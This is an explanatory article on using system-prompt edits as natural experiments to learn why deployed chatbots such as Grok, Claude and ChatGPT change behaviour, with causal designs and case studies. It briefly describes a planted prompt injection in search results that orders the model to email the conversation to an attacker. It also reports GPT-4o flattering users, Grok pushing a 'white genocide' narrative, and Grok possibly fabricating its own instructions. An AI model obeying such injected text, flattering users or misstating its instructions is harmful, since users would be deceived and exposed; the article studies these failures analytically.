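# System prompt edits as natural experiments on deployed chatbots

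## What is a system prompt, and why treat an edit to one as an experiment?

A system prompt is text that a chatbot's developer places before the user's first message. Users of ChatGPT, Claude or Grok normally don't see it. It gives the language model a name and a tone, lists the tools it can call, and sets out which requests to refuse. Developers can rewrite it at any time, and the chatbot may behave differently the next day even though nobody has retrained the model. Such an edit is attractive to anyone studying why chatbots behave as they do, because it looks like an experiment in which one thing changed. The best-known cases are the edits to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, that accompanied public scandals in 2025.

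System prompts consist largely of routine instructions. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) covers 407 prompts from 62 vendors, most of them leaked or reconstructed, and sorts their contents by function. About 58% of the words concerned tools and protocols, such as how to run a search or edit a file, and about 5% concerned safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier chose the right category for only 35 of 48 sample passages. Prompts for chat assistants averaged about 5,600 words, and in the product lines the study tracked over time, thousands of words changed between releases. An edit to the prompt alone can therefore contain many changes at once.

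### One message, from question to reply

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether the Philadelphia 76ers won last night, an example that Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026) reproduce in *Who Controls the Conversation?* Before any model runs, the company's servers look up the user's account, check which product tests it belongs to and choose a model to answer (routing). The software then assembles one long text that starts with the system prompt, continues with any saved preferences and earlier turns, and ends with the user's question.

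This question needs fresh information, so the model produces a search command, and the software runs the search and appends the results. Developers intend instructions in the system prompt to outrank the user's, and the user's to outrank anything on a web page. In the example, one search result contains a planted order to email the conversation to an attacker, which the model should ignore. Models learn this ranking in training but don't always follow it, and some follow their system prompts more closely than others.

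The model then uses its weights, the numbers it learned in training, to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) from the assembled text. The software draws a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the reply is complete. Sampling settings affect the draw. At a low "temperature", for example, the software nearly always picks the most likely token, and raising the temperature makes it pick less likely ones more often. Because of these draws, the same question can get different answers. Finally, the product may pass the draft through a safety filter, and the app formats the result.

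The deployed configuration is everything that shapes the reply: weights, system prompt, search, filters, routing and sampling settings. Each component works on what earlier ones produced, so it can be hard to tell which of them caused a result. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) describes a hypothetical mental-health chatbot that a company provides for its staff. An employee in a moment of stress writes that they feel overwhelmed. A database adds their recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a separate service classifies the case as a crisis, the language model writes a crisis response, and the exchange ends in a formal report. An observer who saw only the outcome might conclude that the model overreacts, though its response was reasonable given the text it received.

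### How training sets the weights

A language model is a network of simple units joined by connections, whose strengths are called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that training algorithms adjust these weights when the model makes mistakes. During pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. It can then continue a passage convincingly, but it doesn't yet have a consistent manner as an assistant.

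Post-training shapes how a model responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure. Developers first train the model on ideal responses written by people or other models. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model generates responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative importance given to each signal affects how the model behaves.

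Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, illustrates how much post-training matters. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes two variants that share a base model and differ only in the last rounds of post-training. One follows instructions directly, while the other reasons at length before it answers. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) also includes a training timetable, which commercial developers seldom publish. The larger reasoning model took about 56 days from the start of training to evaluation, on a cluster of 1,024 high-end chips. Pretraining took about 47 of those days and post-training about nine.

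Once training stops, a chatbot's weights stay fixed until the developer trains the model further or replaces it. Talking to the chatbot does not change them. Editing the system prompt means changing a text file, which takes minutes, and the developer can undo the edit by restoring the old text. OpenAI changed both the prompt and the weights in April 2025, after an update left GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, flattering its users. The company edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night and began restoring the previous weights on Monday. Restoring them took around 24 hours, even though the older model was already available. Producing corrected weights takes more work, because it requires another round of post-training and testing.

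### The same model in an app and through the API

Developers also sell access to their models through an API, which lets other software query a model without going through the consumer app. Anthropic's *System prompts* page states that the Claude apps use a system prompt at the start of every conversation and that updates to it do not apply to the API. Programmers who use the API write their own system prompt or omit it. The same model can therefore receive quite different text in the app and through the API, and the app may also add its own routing, filters and settings.

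The resulting differences are large enough to matter. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini apps and to the closest matching API models, within seconds of each other. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, the API models scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average than the apps. The widest gap was on a sycophancy test, which measures how often a model sides with the storyteller in both of two opposite versions of a dispute. Higher scores mean less sycophancy, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 72.6% through the API but 44.2% in the app.

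The system prompt is an obvious possible cause of the differences between the apps and the API. To test this, Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the companies' prompts to their API queries. The answers became less consistent from run to run, close to the apps' level, but the typical gap in accuracy barely changed, from 6.5 points without the prompts to 6.4 with them. The copies may have been outdated or incomplete, or other parts of the apps may be responsible for the gap. The apps and the API may also have been running different weights, which nobody outside the companies could verify.

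The gap between a model's behaviour in the app and through the API does not always run in the same direction. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues ran 56 conversations of twenty turns each, in which a simulated user voiced delusional or conspiratorial ideas. ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much bad behaviour (flattery, escalation, support for the delusion) through the API as it did in the app. With ChatGPT-5, the app did somewhat worse than the API. Researchers therefore cannot test a model through the API and apply a standard correction to learn how the app behaves.

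### Three things that can change

It helps to write the situation down:

Y = f(W, P, C)

Y is a measured behaviour, such as the share of replies to a set of questions that graders mark as flattering. W is the weights and P is the system prompt. C is everything else: search, filters, routing, sampling settings and the questions that users ask. Nobody knows the function f in any useful detail. Replies vary from one run to the next, so Y has to be an average over many of them.

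A pure prompt edit replaces an old prompt P₀ with a new one P₁ and leaves the rest alone. Its effect is

f(W, P₁, C) − f(W, P₀, C).

New models rarely arrive so neatly. In a bundled release the weights, the system prompt and the surrounding tools change together, and an outsider can observe only

f(W₁, P₁, C₁) − f(W₀, P₀, C₀).

If flattery falls from 30% of replies to 20% after both the weights and the system prompt change, the new weights may account for all ten points. They could just as well have raised flattery by five points while a new line in the prompt cut it by fifteen. Collecting more replies from the old and new products would estimate the two rates more precisely, but it wouldn't show which explanation is right.

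Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, describes such a bundle. On April 16 the company released a new model, Claude Opus 4.7, in its programming tool Claude Code. The same release added a line to the system prompt that capped final responses at 100 words unless the task required more detail. The company also gave the new model a higher default reasoning effort than the old one. A programmer who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 therefore got new weights, a new prompt and a new setting at the same time.

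Coding quality suffered. Anthropic could investigate by deleting lines from the prompt and rerunning its tests, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. It withdrew the line on April 20. Programmers who had switched to Opus 4.7 got the line together with new weights, but the weights had not changed for those who stayed with Opus 4.6. For them, the change was much closer to a pure prompt edit, although other wording in the prompt had also changed.

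Claude Code users had been complaining for weeks before that. The company traced those complaints to a lower default for reasoning effort and a bug that discarded the model's previous reasoning, both of which belong to C. To users, Claude seemed to have got worse across the board, but the API was unaffected. Neumann and colleagues warn of a similar error with prompts: people may mistake the effect of an instruction for a trait of the model.

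Knowing a product's name does little to prevent such mistakes. Kirgis and colleagues tested the same API endpoint twice, two months apart, and found that its behaviour had completely reversed. An outside researcher without access to the individual components cannot directly tell new weights from revised instructions.

### What makes a change a natural experiment

In a randomised experiment, the researcher assigns a treatment by chance. With enough participants, the treated and untreated groups should then be alike in everything else, so a difference in outcomes can reasonably be attributed to the treatment. A natural experiment lacks this random assignment. Craig, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Using natural experiments to evaluate population health and health system interventions*, define it as an event or process outside the researcher's control that divides a population into exposed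 and unexposed groups, or into groups with different degrees of exposure. Their example is the minimum price per unit of alcohol that Scotland introduced in 2018. Researchers compared trends in alcohol-related deaths and hospital admissions in Scotland, before and after the change, with trends in England, which had no such policy.

Some scholars want a stricter definition. *Natural experiments for the evaluation of place-based public health interventions* reports that Dunning would reserve the term "natural experiment" for cases in which exposure is "as-if" random, meaning that the process worked like a lottery although nobody ran one. Craig and colleagues prefer the broader definition, partly because as-if randomness is hard to pin down, and they place such cases at one end of a spectrum.

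Prompt edits fit the broad definition of a natural experiment because the developer chooses the timing for its own reasons and the edit separates earlier conversations from later ones. But they are far from random assignment. Companies often edit a prompt because something has gone wrong in public. In the same days, curious users may flock to the chatbot with provocative questions, and engineers may be adjusting filters or search. If the edit also reaches every user at once, there is no unaffected group for comparison. Developers can run randomised experiments, as OpenAI does when it A/B tests candidate models on a small share of its users, but outsiders seldom see the data.

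How much an observer can learn from a prompt edit depends on whether only P changed, and whether the effect of P is evidence about W. If W or C changed at the same time, the difference in behaviour is the combined effect of all the changes. If only P changed, the comparison holds the weights constant, so it measures how one set of weights responds to two different texts. The observer needs a further argument to infer what training put into those weights, or what different training would have done.

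## What must stay constant for a before-and-after comparison to isolate the prompt?

The simplest way to study a prompt edit is a before-and-after comparison. An observer asks the chatbot the same questions before and after the edit and subtracts one average from the other. If other things changed as well, the difference has two parts:

f(W₁, P₁, C₁) − f(W₀, P₀, C₀) = [f(W₀, P₁, C₀) − f(W₀, P₀, C₀)] + [f(W₁, P₁, C₁) − f(W₀, P₁, C₀)]

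The first bracket is the effect of the new prompt with the old weights and surroundings, which is what the observer wants to measure. The second is the effect of everything else that changed, and the observer needs reasons to believe it is close to zero.

### The conditions, and the errors they prevent

A before-and-after comparison is hard to make without the text and date of the edit. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), xAI and Anthropic publish their chatbots' system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclose nothing about theirs for frontier systems. Published prompts can still be incomplete. xAI blamed Grok's antisemitic posts of July 2025 on a line that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison could not find in the prompts the company had published until then. Edits can also come too close together to separate their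 effects. Neumann and colleagues reproduce successive changes made to one Grok prompt in a single week of the same month. Weekly averages before and after one of those edits would have covered others too.

The weights must be the same in both periods. If the developer swaps the model in the same week as the prompt edit, the observer will attribute an effect of training to the prompt. Developers can make such a swap without announcing it. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, Vasilyev (2026) asked five chatbot configurations to score the same 40 actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms twice a day for 30 days from September 13, 2026. Claude Sonnet 5 usually gave January 2026 as its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data end, but on six days it gave the end of August. On those days its comments were about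 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. Vasilyev takes this as a sign that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

A change in routing can shift the average rate of a behavior even when no model changes. Suppose a product sends 20% of questions to a model that flatters in 40% of its replies, and the rest to a model that flatters in 10%, so 16% of all replies contain flattery. If the company starts sending 60% of questions to the more flattering model, the figure rises to 28%. If the prompt changed on the same day, an observer who didn't know about the routing change would attribute the increase to the prompt.

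The sources the chatbot searches should also stay the same. A public scandal produces many web articles about the chatbot, and these can alter its answers to questions about itself or the topic of the scandal. The observer would then mistake the effect of the news for the effect of the edit. Asking questions that need no search reduces this risk.

The questions must stay constant, but real users don't ask the same ones every week. According to *Asking Grok* (2026), most people who call on Grok in public threads on X do so only once, while the most active 1% account for 8.56% of all activity. Returning users more often use it to debate, and one-time users ask more about entertainment. If news of an edit attracts many new users, Grok's average reply can change because the questions changed. Using a fixed list of questions solves this problem, though the list may not represent what people actually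 ask.

Scores can vary even when the list of items is fixed. Vasilyev shuffled his items each day but kept the same order for both runs within a day. Two runs by the same chatbot on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5. For every chatbot, runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more than runs on the same day, and he thinks the new order is the most likely reason.

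The safety filter has to stay constant. If a company tightens it on the day it edits the prompt, the filter may block the worst drafts and make the model look better behaved. The observer's scoring has to stay constant too. SpeechMap, a project that compares how AI companies' models handle contentious requests, switched its judge model to Grok 4.1 Fast, which cut the cost per model tested from $9.91 to $0.66, and found that the standings did not shift dramatically. Even so, using one judge before an edit and another after it would mix the difference between the judges into the result.

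Carry-over is an effect of the old prompt that outlasts an edit because earlier outputs remain in threads or search results. After a developer deletes an instruction, a long conversation still contains replies written under it, which the model uses as context for its next reply. This makes the deletion's effect look smaller than it is. Starting a new chat removes the old replies but not old posts on the web, which is why xAI told Grok in July 2025 to distrust outside sources about its identity (quoted in Willison, 2025).

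Finally, the observer needs enough replies to tell an effect from random variation. For two averages based on n₀ and n₁ independent replies, with standard deviations s₀ and s₁, the standard error of the difference is

√(s₀²/n₀ + s₁²/n₁).

If flattery falls from 30% of replies to 20%, with 50 replies in each period, the standard error of the difference is 8.6 percentage points. The ten-point fall is only 1.2 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. With 400 replies in each period, the standard error is about three points, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. These calculations assume that the replies are independent. A thousand replies collected in one afternoon may all reflect the same temporary fault, and they are poor evidence of how much the chatbot varies from day to day.

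### Interrupted time series, reversal and difference-in-differences

An outsider can't make a company hold everything constant, but three designs rule out some of the alternatives.

An interrupted time series uses many measurements on each side of the edit instead of one. The observer fits a line to the earlier measurements and asks whether the later ones depart from it. With an edit at time t*, a common form is

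Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Aₜ + β₃(t − t*)Aₜ + noise,

where Aₜ is 0 before the edit and 1 afterwards. β₁ is the trend that already existed, β₂ is the sudden jump at the edit, and β₃ is the change in slope. A plain before-and-after comparison would count the existing trend as part of the effect.

An example from web traffic shows how large that error can be. *Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (2026) studies an attempt to draw more visitors from ChatGPT to a set of web pages, with 26 weeks of data before the intervention and 21 after. The referral measure was already growing by 2.7% a week. By the last four weeks it was 4.85 times its earlier average, but the model's estimate of the jump at the intervention was only 82%, with a 95% confidence interval from 31% to 154%. The rest of the increase came mostly from growth already under way.

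The same work includes a placebo test, in which the analysts pretended that the intervention had happened on each of a series of earlier dates. The largest false jump was slightly bigger than the real one (0.65 against 0.60 on a logarithmic scale), and the p-value rose from 0.001 in the regression to 0.16 in the placebo test. The analysts called the effect suggestive. Half a year of weekly data was too short and noisy to show whether the effect was real, and observers of a prompt edit often have only a few days of data.

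A longer series also helps identify temporary episodes. On five of the seven days from September 15 to 21, Claude Opus 5 gave Vasilyev markedly more neutral scores than usual, with less confidence. This stopped on September 22, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic has published only one version of the Opus 5 system prompt, dated July 24, so no documented edit explains the episode. If Anthropic had edited the prompt on September 22, someone comparing that day with only the previous day or two could have credited the edit with making Claude more decisive. The daily series, however, showed that scores had been ordinary earlier in the month.

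Gradual launches make it harder to say when the "before" period ends. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025), the platform had begun A/B testing its AI feature about six months before the full launch, so the researchers dated the interruption from the start of testing. After that date, the trend in petition outcomes seemed to steepen both in countries that got the feature and in countries that did not. A time series from the first group alone would have made the feature look more successful than it was.

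In a reversal, the developer applies an edit and later withdraws it, as Anthropic did with its short-lived 100-word cap in Claude Code. If the behaviour appears with the edit and disappears when it is withdrawn, any rival cause must have started and stopped on the same dates. Several switches back and forth are more convincing. Sonnet 5's spell of unusual answers had a one-day break on September 22, when the model again reported its January cutoff, and both the length of its comments and its ratings of how contested the reforms were returned to normal. Both shifted again the next day. This is good evidence that Anthropic switched what it was serving, but the pattern would look the same whether the company had switched weights, prompt or some other setting.

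Reversals also have weaknesses. A behaviour can persist through carry-over after the developer has removed its cause, and a developer who withdraws an edit during a public crisis may make other fixes at the same time.

Difference-in-differences uses a comparison service that did not receive the edit. The observer calculates the change in the edited product and subtracts the change in the other one:

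(edited after − edited before) − (comparison after − comparison before).

The company's own API is an obvious comparison for a prompt edit in an app, because it doesn't receive the app's prompt. If new weights reached both, subtracting the API's change in behavior from the app's would remove their effect, as long as it was the same in each. The method assumes that the app and the API would have changed by the same amount without the edit. It can't separate the edit's effect from that of anything else that changed only in the app.

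The API may also have its own prompts and filters. Microsoft Azure's product page *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* (2025) describes a fixed block of safety text that xAI's API places before every request, along with input filters. If xAI revised that text in the same week as the app's prompt, the API used for comparison would have changed too.

### Grok's rating of a pseudo-scientific claim

*Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina, 2026) provides the data for a difference-in-differences calculation on Grok. The researchers asked chatbots to rate the scientific reliability of three statements from 0 to 100. One, based on the writings of the ethnonationalist author Frank Salter, started from accepted ideas about kin selection and ended with the unsupported conclusion that migration and mixing destroy an evolutionary benefit. The other two were controls: a textbook summary of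 natural selection, and the discredited claim that children directly inherit traits their parents acquired in life.

The first snapshot ran from October 27 to November 3, 2025, and the second from November 8 to 11. Both covered Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Scripts queried the APIs at temperature 0, with 20 to 30 repetitions per condition. The researchers tested the web versions by hand, using two accounts per model and a new chat for every run. The results for Grok 4 and the Salter statement were as follows.

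| | Oct 27–Nov 3 | Nov 8–11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web, mean score | 33.2 | 71.0 | +37.8 |
| Web, standard deviation | 30.6 | 2.0 | −28.6 |
| API, mean score | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences is therefore

(71.0 − 33.2) − (24.8 − 24.8) = 37.8 points.

In every snapshot, all the models rated the textbook control statement between 95 and 100 on average and the discredited one between 0 and 5. A fault that inflated every score would have raised the ratings of the discredited statement too.

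The mean poorly describes what changed on the web. Grok's scores for the same question ranged from 10 to 92 in the first snapshot and lay between 70 and 75 in the second. Some users would have seen a much higher score than before, but anyone who had received the 92 would have seen a lower one.

That fall in variance may be a clue to the cause. Suppose 78% of the early replies came from a configuration that scored the claim at 17, and 22% from one that scored it at 90. The mean would be about 33 and the standard deviation about 30, close to what the researchers found. If the company then sent every question to a single configuration, the variance would drop sharply. But a single unstable configuration could also have produced the early spread, and we can't tell which explanation is right from the mean and standard deviation alone. Individual scores with the time and account attached would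 help.

It is also unclear how precise the 37.8 is. Scarso and colleagues don't report the number of web runs in these two snapshots, which they describe as exploratory and smaller than the later ones. In later web tests they report 15 runs for some models. With 15 runs in each snapshot, the standard error of the web change would be about 8 points, and random variation between replies would be unlikely to explain a rise of 38. With five, it would be about 14 points, and the evidence would be considerably weaker. Both calculations assume independent runs. All the web runs came from two accounts, so if xAI assigned accounts to test groups, the sample effectively had only two units.

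Other figures from the study are a reason for caution about large jumps in general. Gemini's web scores in the first snapshot had a standard deviation of 25.2, so Grok was not the only chatbot with erratic scores that week. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average API score fell from 63.3 in the first snapshot to 40.0 in late November, with no reported edit. Because the study has only one measurement period before the change, we can't check whether Grok's web and API scores had been moving in parallel.

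### Was the prompt responsible?

Scarso and colleagues call the change a "silent patch". The evidence that it was a prompt edit is thin. On November 7, between the two snapshots, Elon Musk reposted a message citing sources inside xAI about an update to Grok's system prompts. The timing fits, but xAI published nothing documenting the update, and the researchers write that they do not know why or how the web version changed.

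Another possible explanation is that xAI started sending web questions to Grok 4 Fast in early November. In a third snapshot, on November 23 and 24, Grok 4 Fast gave the claim exactly 70 in all 20 API runs, while Grok 4 averaged 24.2. Rerouting would therefore have raised the web mean to about 70 and removed most of the variation. Scarso and colleagues do not draw this inference from their published figures, and there is no direct evidence that xAI rerouted the traffic. But the difference-in-differences would look the same for rerouting as for an edit to the web prompt, because neither would change Grok 4's API scores.

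xAI was in fact changing models at the time. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the announcement of that model, the company disclosed that it had quietly sent a growing share of traffic on its website, X and its mobile apps to preliminary versions of Grok 4.1 from November 1 to 14. That period covers the last three days of the first snapshot and all of the second. When xAI announced the model on November 17, it was not yet available through the public API, as VentureBeat reported. The flat API scores therefore can't rule out new weights on the web, since the API was still serving the old model.

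Later results fit this explanation fairly well. In late November the web version, by then running what Scarso and colleagues identify as Grok 4.1 Fast, averaged 71.7, almost the same as its 71.0 two weeks earlier. The same model averaged 74.8 through the API, so it rated the claim highly even without the web prompt. But only part of the traffic went to the preliminary versions during the rollout, and every score in the second snapshot was between 70 and 75, so the explanation requires that the testers' two accounts got the new model nearly every time. No one has published how those preliminary versions rated the claim, and an edited prompt that stayed in place could also explain the steady web scores.

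In February 2026 the web and API scores diverged again. Grok 4.1 Fast still averaged 75.0 through the API, but its web mean fell from 71.7 to 5.5, with scores of 0 in 13 of 15 runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. The difference-in-differences was −66.4 points, far larger than the change in November. Nobody has linked this drop to a prompt edit. Scarso and colleagues suspect a malfunction, partly because the model in one run answered 40 and then added a 0. A researcher who saw only the mean might have concluded that xAI had taught Grok to reject pseudo-science.

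Running the old and new web prompts on Grok 4 through the API (prompt replay) would test the prompt explanation much more directly, but it requires the exact text of both prompts. The November data support the claim that something in Grok's deployed configuration changed on the web but not in the API. The change could have been a prompt edit, a new route, new weights, or a combination of these.

### A redesign, a trial and a set of bugs

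The responses of Mistral's chatbot changed on a clear date, but the cause is unclear. On September 27, 2026, halfway through Vasilyev's 30 days, Mistral moved his account to a new interface that merged its earlier chat and work products. The average comment on a presidential action grew from 31 characters to 90. Average confidence fell from 4.05 to 2.92 on a five-point scale, and the scores became milder, with their average magnitude falling from 3.20 to 2.50. On every day after the switch, comments were longer and confidence was lower than on any day before it.

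This step is about as clean as an interrupted time series can show, and the other chatbots' scores did not shift with it. Mistral's scores went from 0.85 points away from the other four chatbots' same-day average to 0.51 points away. Chance and general news therefore explain the change poorly. But Mistral had documented that the old mode ran on its Magistral reasoning models, and it did not say which model ran the new one. The "Think" option had also become a switch for longer, agent-like work. Weights, prompt and tools may all have changed on the same day, as in a bundled release.

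In another case the researchers had both prompts and every conversation, but the users changed. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2027), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, analysed a trial in which GPT-4o guided young adults through four days of reflection on their careers. The trial ran first with students. The team then rewrote the system prompt and repeated the trial with participants recruited online from across the United States. The second group was older (25.5 years on average, against 20.8) and had a smaller share of women. In each study the team randomised people between the chatbot and a written questionnaire, but not between the two prompts.

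Praise fell from 84% of the chatbot's turns in the first study to 52% in the second. The old prompt told it not to overdo positive feedback, and the new one told it more firmly not to validate everything the user said. Nepal and colleagues treat the difference as descriptive, since it could come from the prompt, the participants or both. In the second study, the chatbot praised people about half the time whether they were exploring options, describing obstacles or barely answering, and 67% of the time when they committed to a plan, so a different mix of such turns could hardly explain a gap of 32 points. But the rate varied from 24% to 73% between individuals, so the change of participants may have contributed.

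An instruction that seems to have had no effect is easier to interpret. Only the second prompt asked for gently challenging questions, but the chatbot challenged participants in 1.1% of turns in the first study and 1.2% in the second. If the instruction did work, the new participants must have lowered the rate by almost exactly as much as the instruction raised it. However, the human coders agreed less on "challenge" than on any other category.

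Behaviour can also deteriorate when the developer did not mean to change it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces complaints about Claude in August and early September 2025 to three bugs in the systems that serve the model. The company said that these bugs alone were responsible and that it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. One bug, introduced on August 5, initially sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for a much longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 made the problem worse, and the share of affected requests peaked at 16% two days later.

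The other two faults appeared on August 25 and 26, and both caused bad replies by disrupting sampling, the step that selects each token. A misconfigured server sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that didn't belong in the reply, so a user who asked a question in English might see a Thai word in the answer. A separate change to the token-selection code exposed a compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token.

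These faults would have affected any comparison of Claude before and after a prompt edit in the last week of August. Collecting more replies would not necessarily have helped, because routing was "sticky". Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. Some people had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing, and about 30% of those who used Claude Code during the period had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

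The API would have been a poor comparison group because the bugs affected it too. Other companies' cloud platforms would have been better. Misrouting peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's platform and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's. An observer who put the same questions to Sonnet 4 through Anthropic and through Google would have had good reason to suspect Anthropic's servers before the model's weights.

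## What did the 2025 Grok incidents show about cause and effect?

xAI never documented a prompt edit that would explain the jump in Grok's rating of a pseudo-scientific claim in November 2025. Earlier that year, in February, May and July, the company did blame changes in Grok's replies on text that had found its way into the chatbot's instructions. It withdrew the text each time, so each episode has a before, a during and an after. But only in February could outsiders read the offending words while they were in use.

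### February: two names disappear from an answer

xAI introduced Grok 3 on February 17, 2025. The following weekend, according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025), users asked it who the biggest spreader of misinformation was and read its chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers. The reasoning mentioned an explicit instruction not to name Elon Musk or Donald Trump. Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, gives the wording that users found in the system prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

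The instruction was about sources, so it affected Grok's answers through the search step. Grok could still retrieve web pages, but it was supposed to ignore any that accused either man. Without those pages, it had much less basis for naming the two men, which it had done earlier in the week.

Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder and engineering lead, confirmed the edit on Sunday, February 23. He said an employee had made it without asking anyone, that Musk was not involved, and that xAI reverted it as soon as users pointed it out. TechCrunch had reproduced the behaviour once, but by Sunday morning Grok was naming Trump again. Babuschkin gave no start time, but Grok 3 was less than a week old, so the instruction could have affected it for a few days at most.

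Babuschkin implied that the weights stayed the same by describing a change to the prompt, but he did not say so outright. The quick reversal also suggests a text edit rather than new training. But the prompt edit may not have been the only change. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that reviewers missed the edit before a larger update went live. In the same week, xAI added an instruction to stop Grok from commenting on who deserves the death penalty, after Grok had put Trump first on its list. The reverted instruction would stop Grok from naming Trump in an answer about misinformation, but neither the larger update nor the death penalty instruction would obviously do so.

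The behaviour later returned without the instruction. On April 13, The Decoder found that Grok 2 and Grok 3 declined to name a biggest spreader of misinformation and called the question inconclusive, even after rephrasing and follow-up questions. xAI maintained that the prompt had not changed, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). Someone who remembered February could easily have concluded that the old instruction was back.

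The Decoder suspected fine-tuning (a further round of training) or an adjustment to the model's output probabilities. Two models with different weights gave the same cautious answer, so the cause may also have been something they shared, such as search. Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for more openness about such controls.

### May: a few hours of South Africa

At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, someone modified the prompt of the Grok bot that replies to X users when they tag it in a post. xAI said the change was unauthorised and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic (Engadget, *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*). Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa under posts about a wrestling match and HBO's name changes. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) notes that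 there is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers.

The replies went wrong in different ways. When one user asked about the baseball player Gunnar Henderson's statistics, Grok answered and then moved on to farm attacks and a protest song. When another user asked about a pitcher's pay, it did not mention baseball. The business channel CNBC reproduced the behaviour.

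Chatbots almost never discuss South African farm murders in answer to a baseball question, so even a handful of such answers is strong evidence that something had changed.

The end of the episode is less precisely known than its start. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* describes an afternoon of such replies that subsided after a few hours, while Engadget places them in the early hours of the day. TechCentral's *Grok's South Africa blunder raises alarms over chatbot oversight* (2025) reports that xAI said it had investigated and reversed the modification. The next day, Grok seemed normal and refused to discuss this and other conspiracy theories. A week later, it was answering questions about the subject using mainstream academic sources, so xAI may have made further changes.

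As in February, xAI blamed the prompt and did not explicitly rule out new weights. Before xAI explained the incident, two computer scientists told 404 Media that they also suspected the prompt. Matthew Guzdial of the University of Alberta argued that a subtler change to the weights would have affected only relevant questions and taken longer to make. He thought Grok gave off-topic answers because someone had inserted a block of text about South Africa before users' questions.

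Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech also pointed to the system prompt, but he listed alternatives. xAI might have fine-tuned Grok on too narrow a set of examples, so that it applied a newly learned pattern everywhere. Or it might have steered the model internally, as Anthropic had done in 2024 with a version of Claude that constantly brought up the Golden Gate Bridge. That example weakens Guzdial's argument, because Claude also mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions, and a prompt wasn't the cause. The quick recovery doesn't rule out steering either, since a company could presumably switch it off as fast as it could restore the old prompt.

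Landymore's *Grok AI Claims Elon Musk Told It to Go on Lunatic Rants* describes another theory, from Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta. Grok had repeatedly referred to a "Post Analysis". Fraser guessed that a separate program with access to search wrote this analysis and inserted it into the text that Grok read, and that xAI had given the instruction to that program. If so, the instruction was not in Grok's system prompt, and the change belongs under C, the rest of the deployed configuration. The prompts that xAI published afterwards contained mainly technical instructions and no evidence of political influence, according to heise online's *Manipulation of the system prompt*. This is equally consistent with Fraser's theory and with a system prompt edit that xAI had since deleted.

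xAI did not disclose the text of the modification. The only candidate comes from Grok, which gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci a supposedly verbatim instruction to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even in answer to unrelated questions. Tufekci warned that Grok might have made this up. Landymore points out that Grok also cited users' posts and press reports as evidence of tampering, so it could have pieced the instruction together from public speculation. And when CNBC asked whether it had been programmed to promote the idea, Grok answered no. In February, Grok's description of its own instructions had been useful because an xAI engineer confirmed it. In May nobody did.

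Grok also wrote on May 15 that it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, a piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that xAI attributed this to the same unauthorised modification, but The Decoder wrote that xAI had not clarified the connection. The instructions that xAI published that day included the lines "You are extremely skeptical. You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media," according to Newsday. This authorised part of the restored prompt may have encouraged the Holocaust reply, whether or not any of the unauthorised modification remained.

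### July, hour by hour

Many more things changed in July. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media", and in June he asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train it on. On Friday, July 4, he announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly", which could have meant new weights, new instructions or both.

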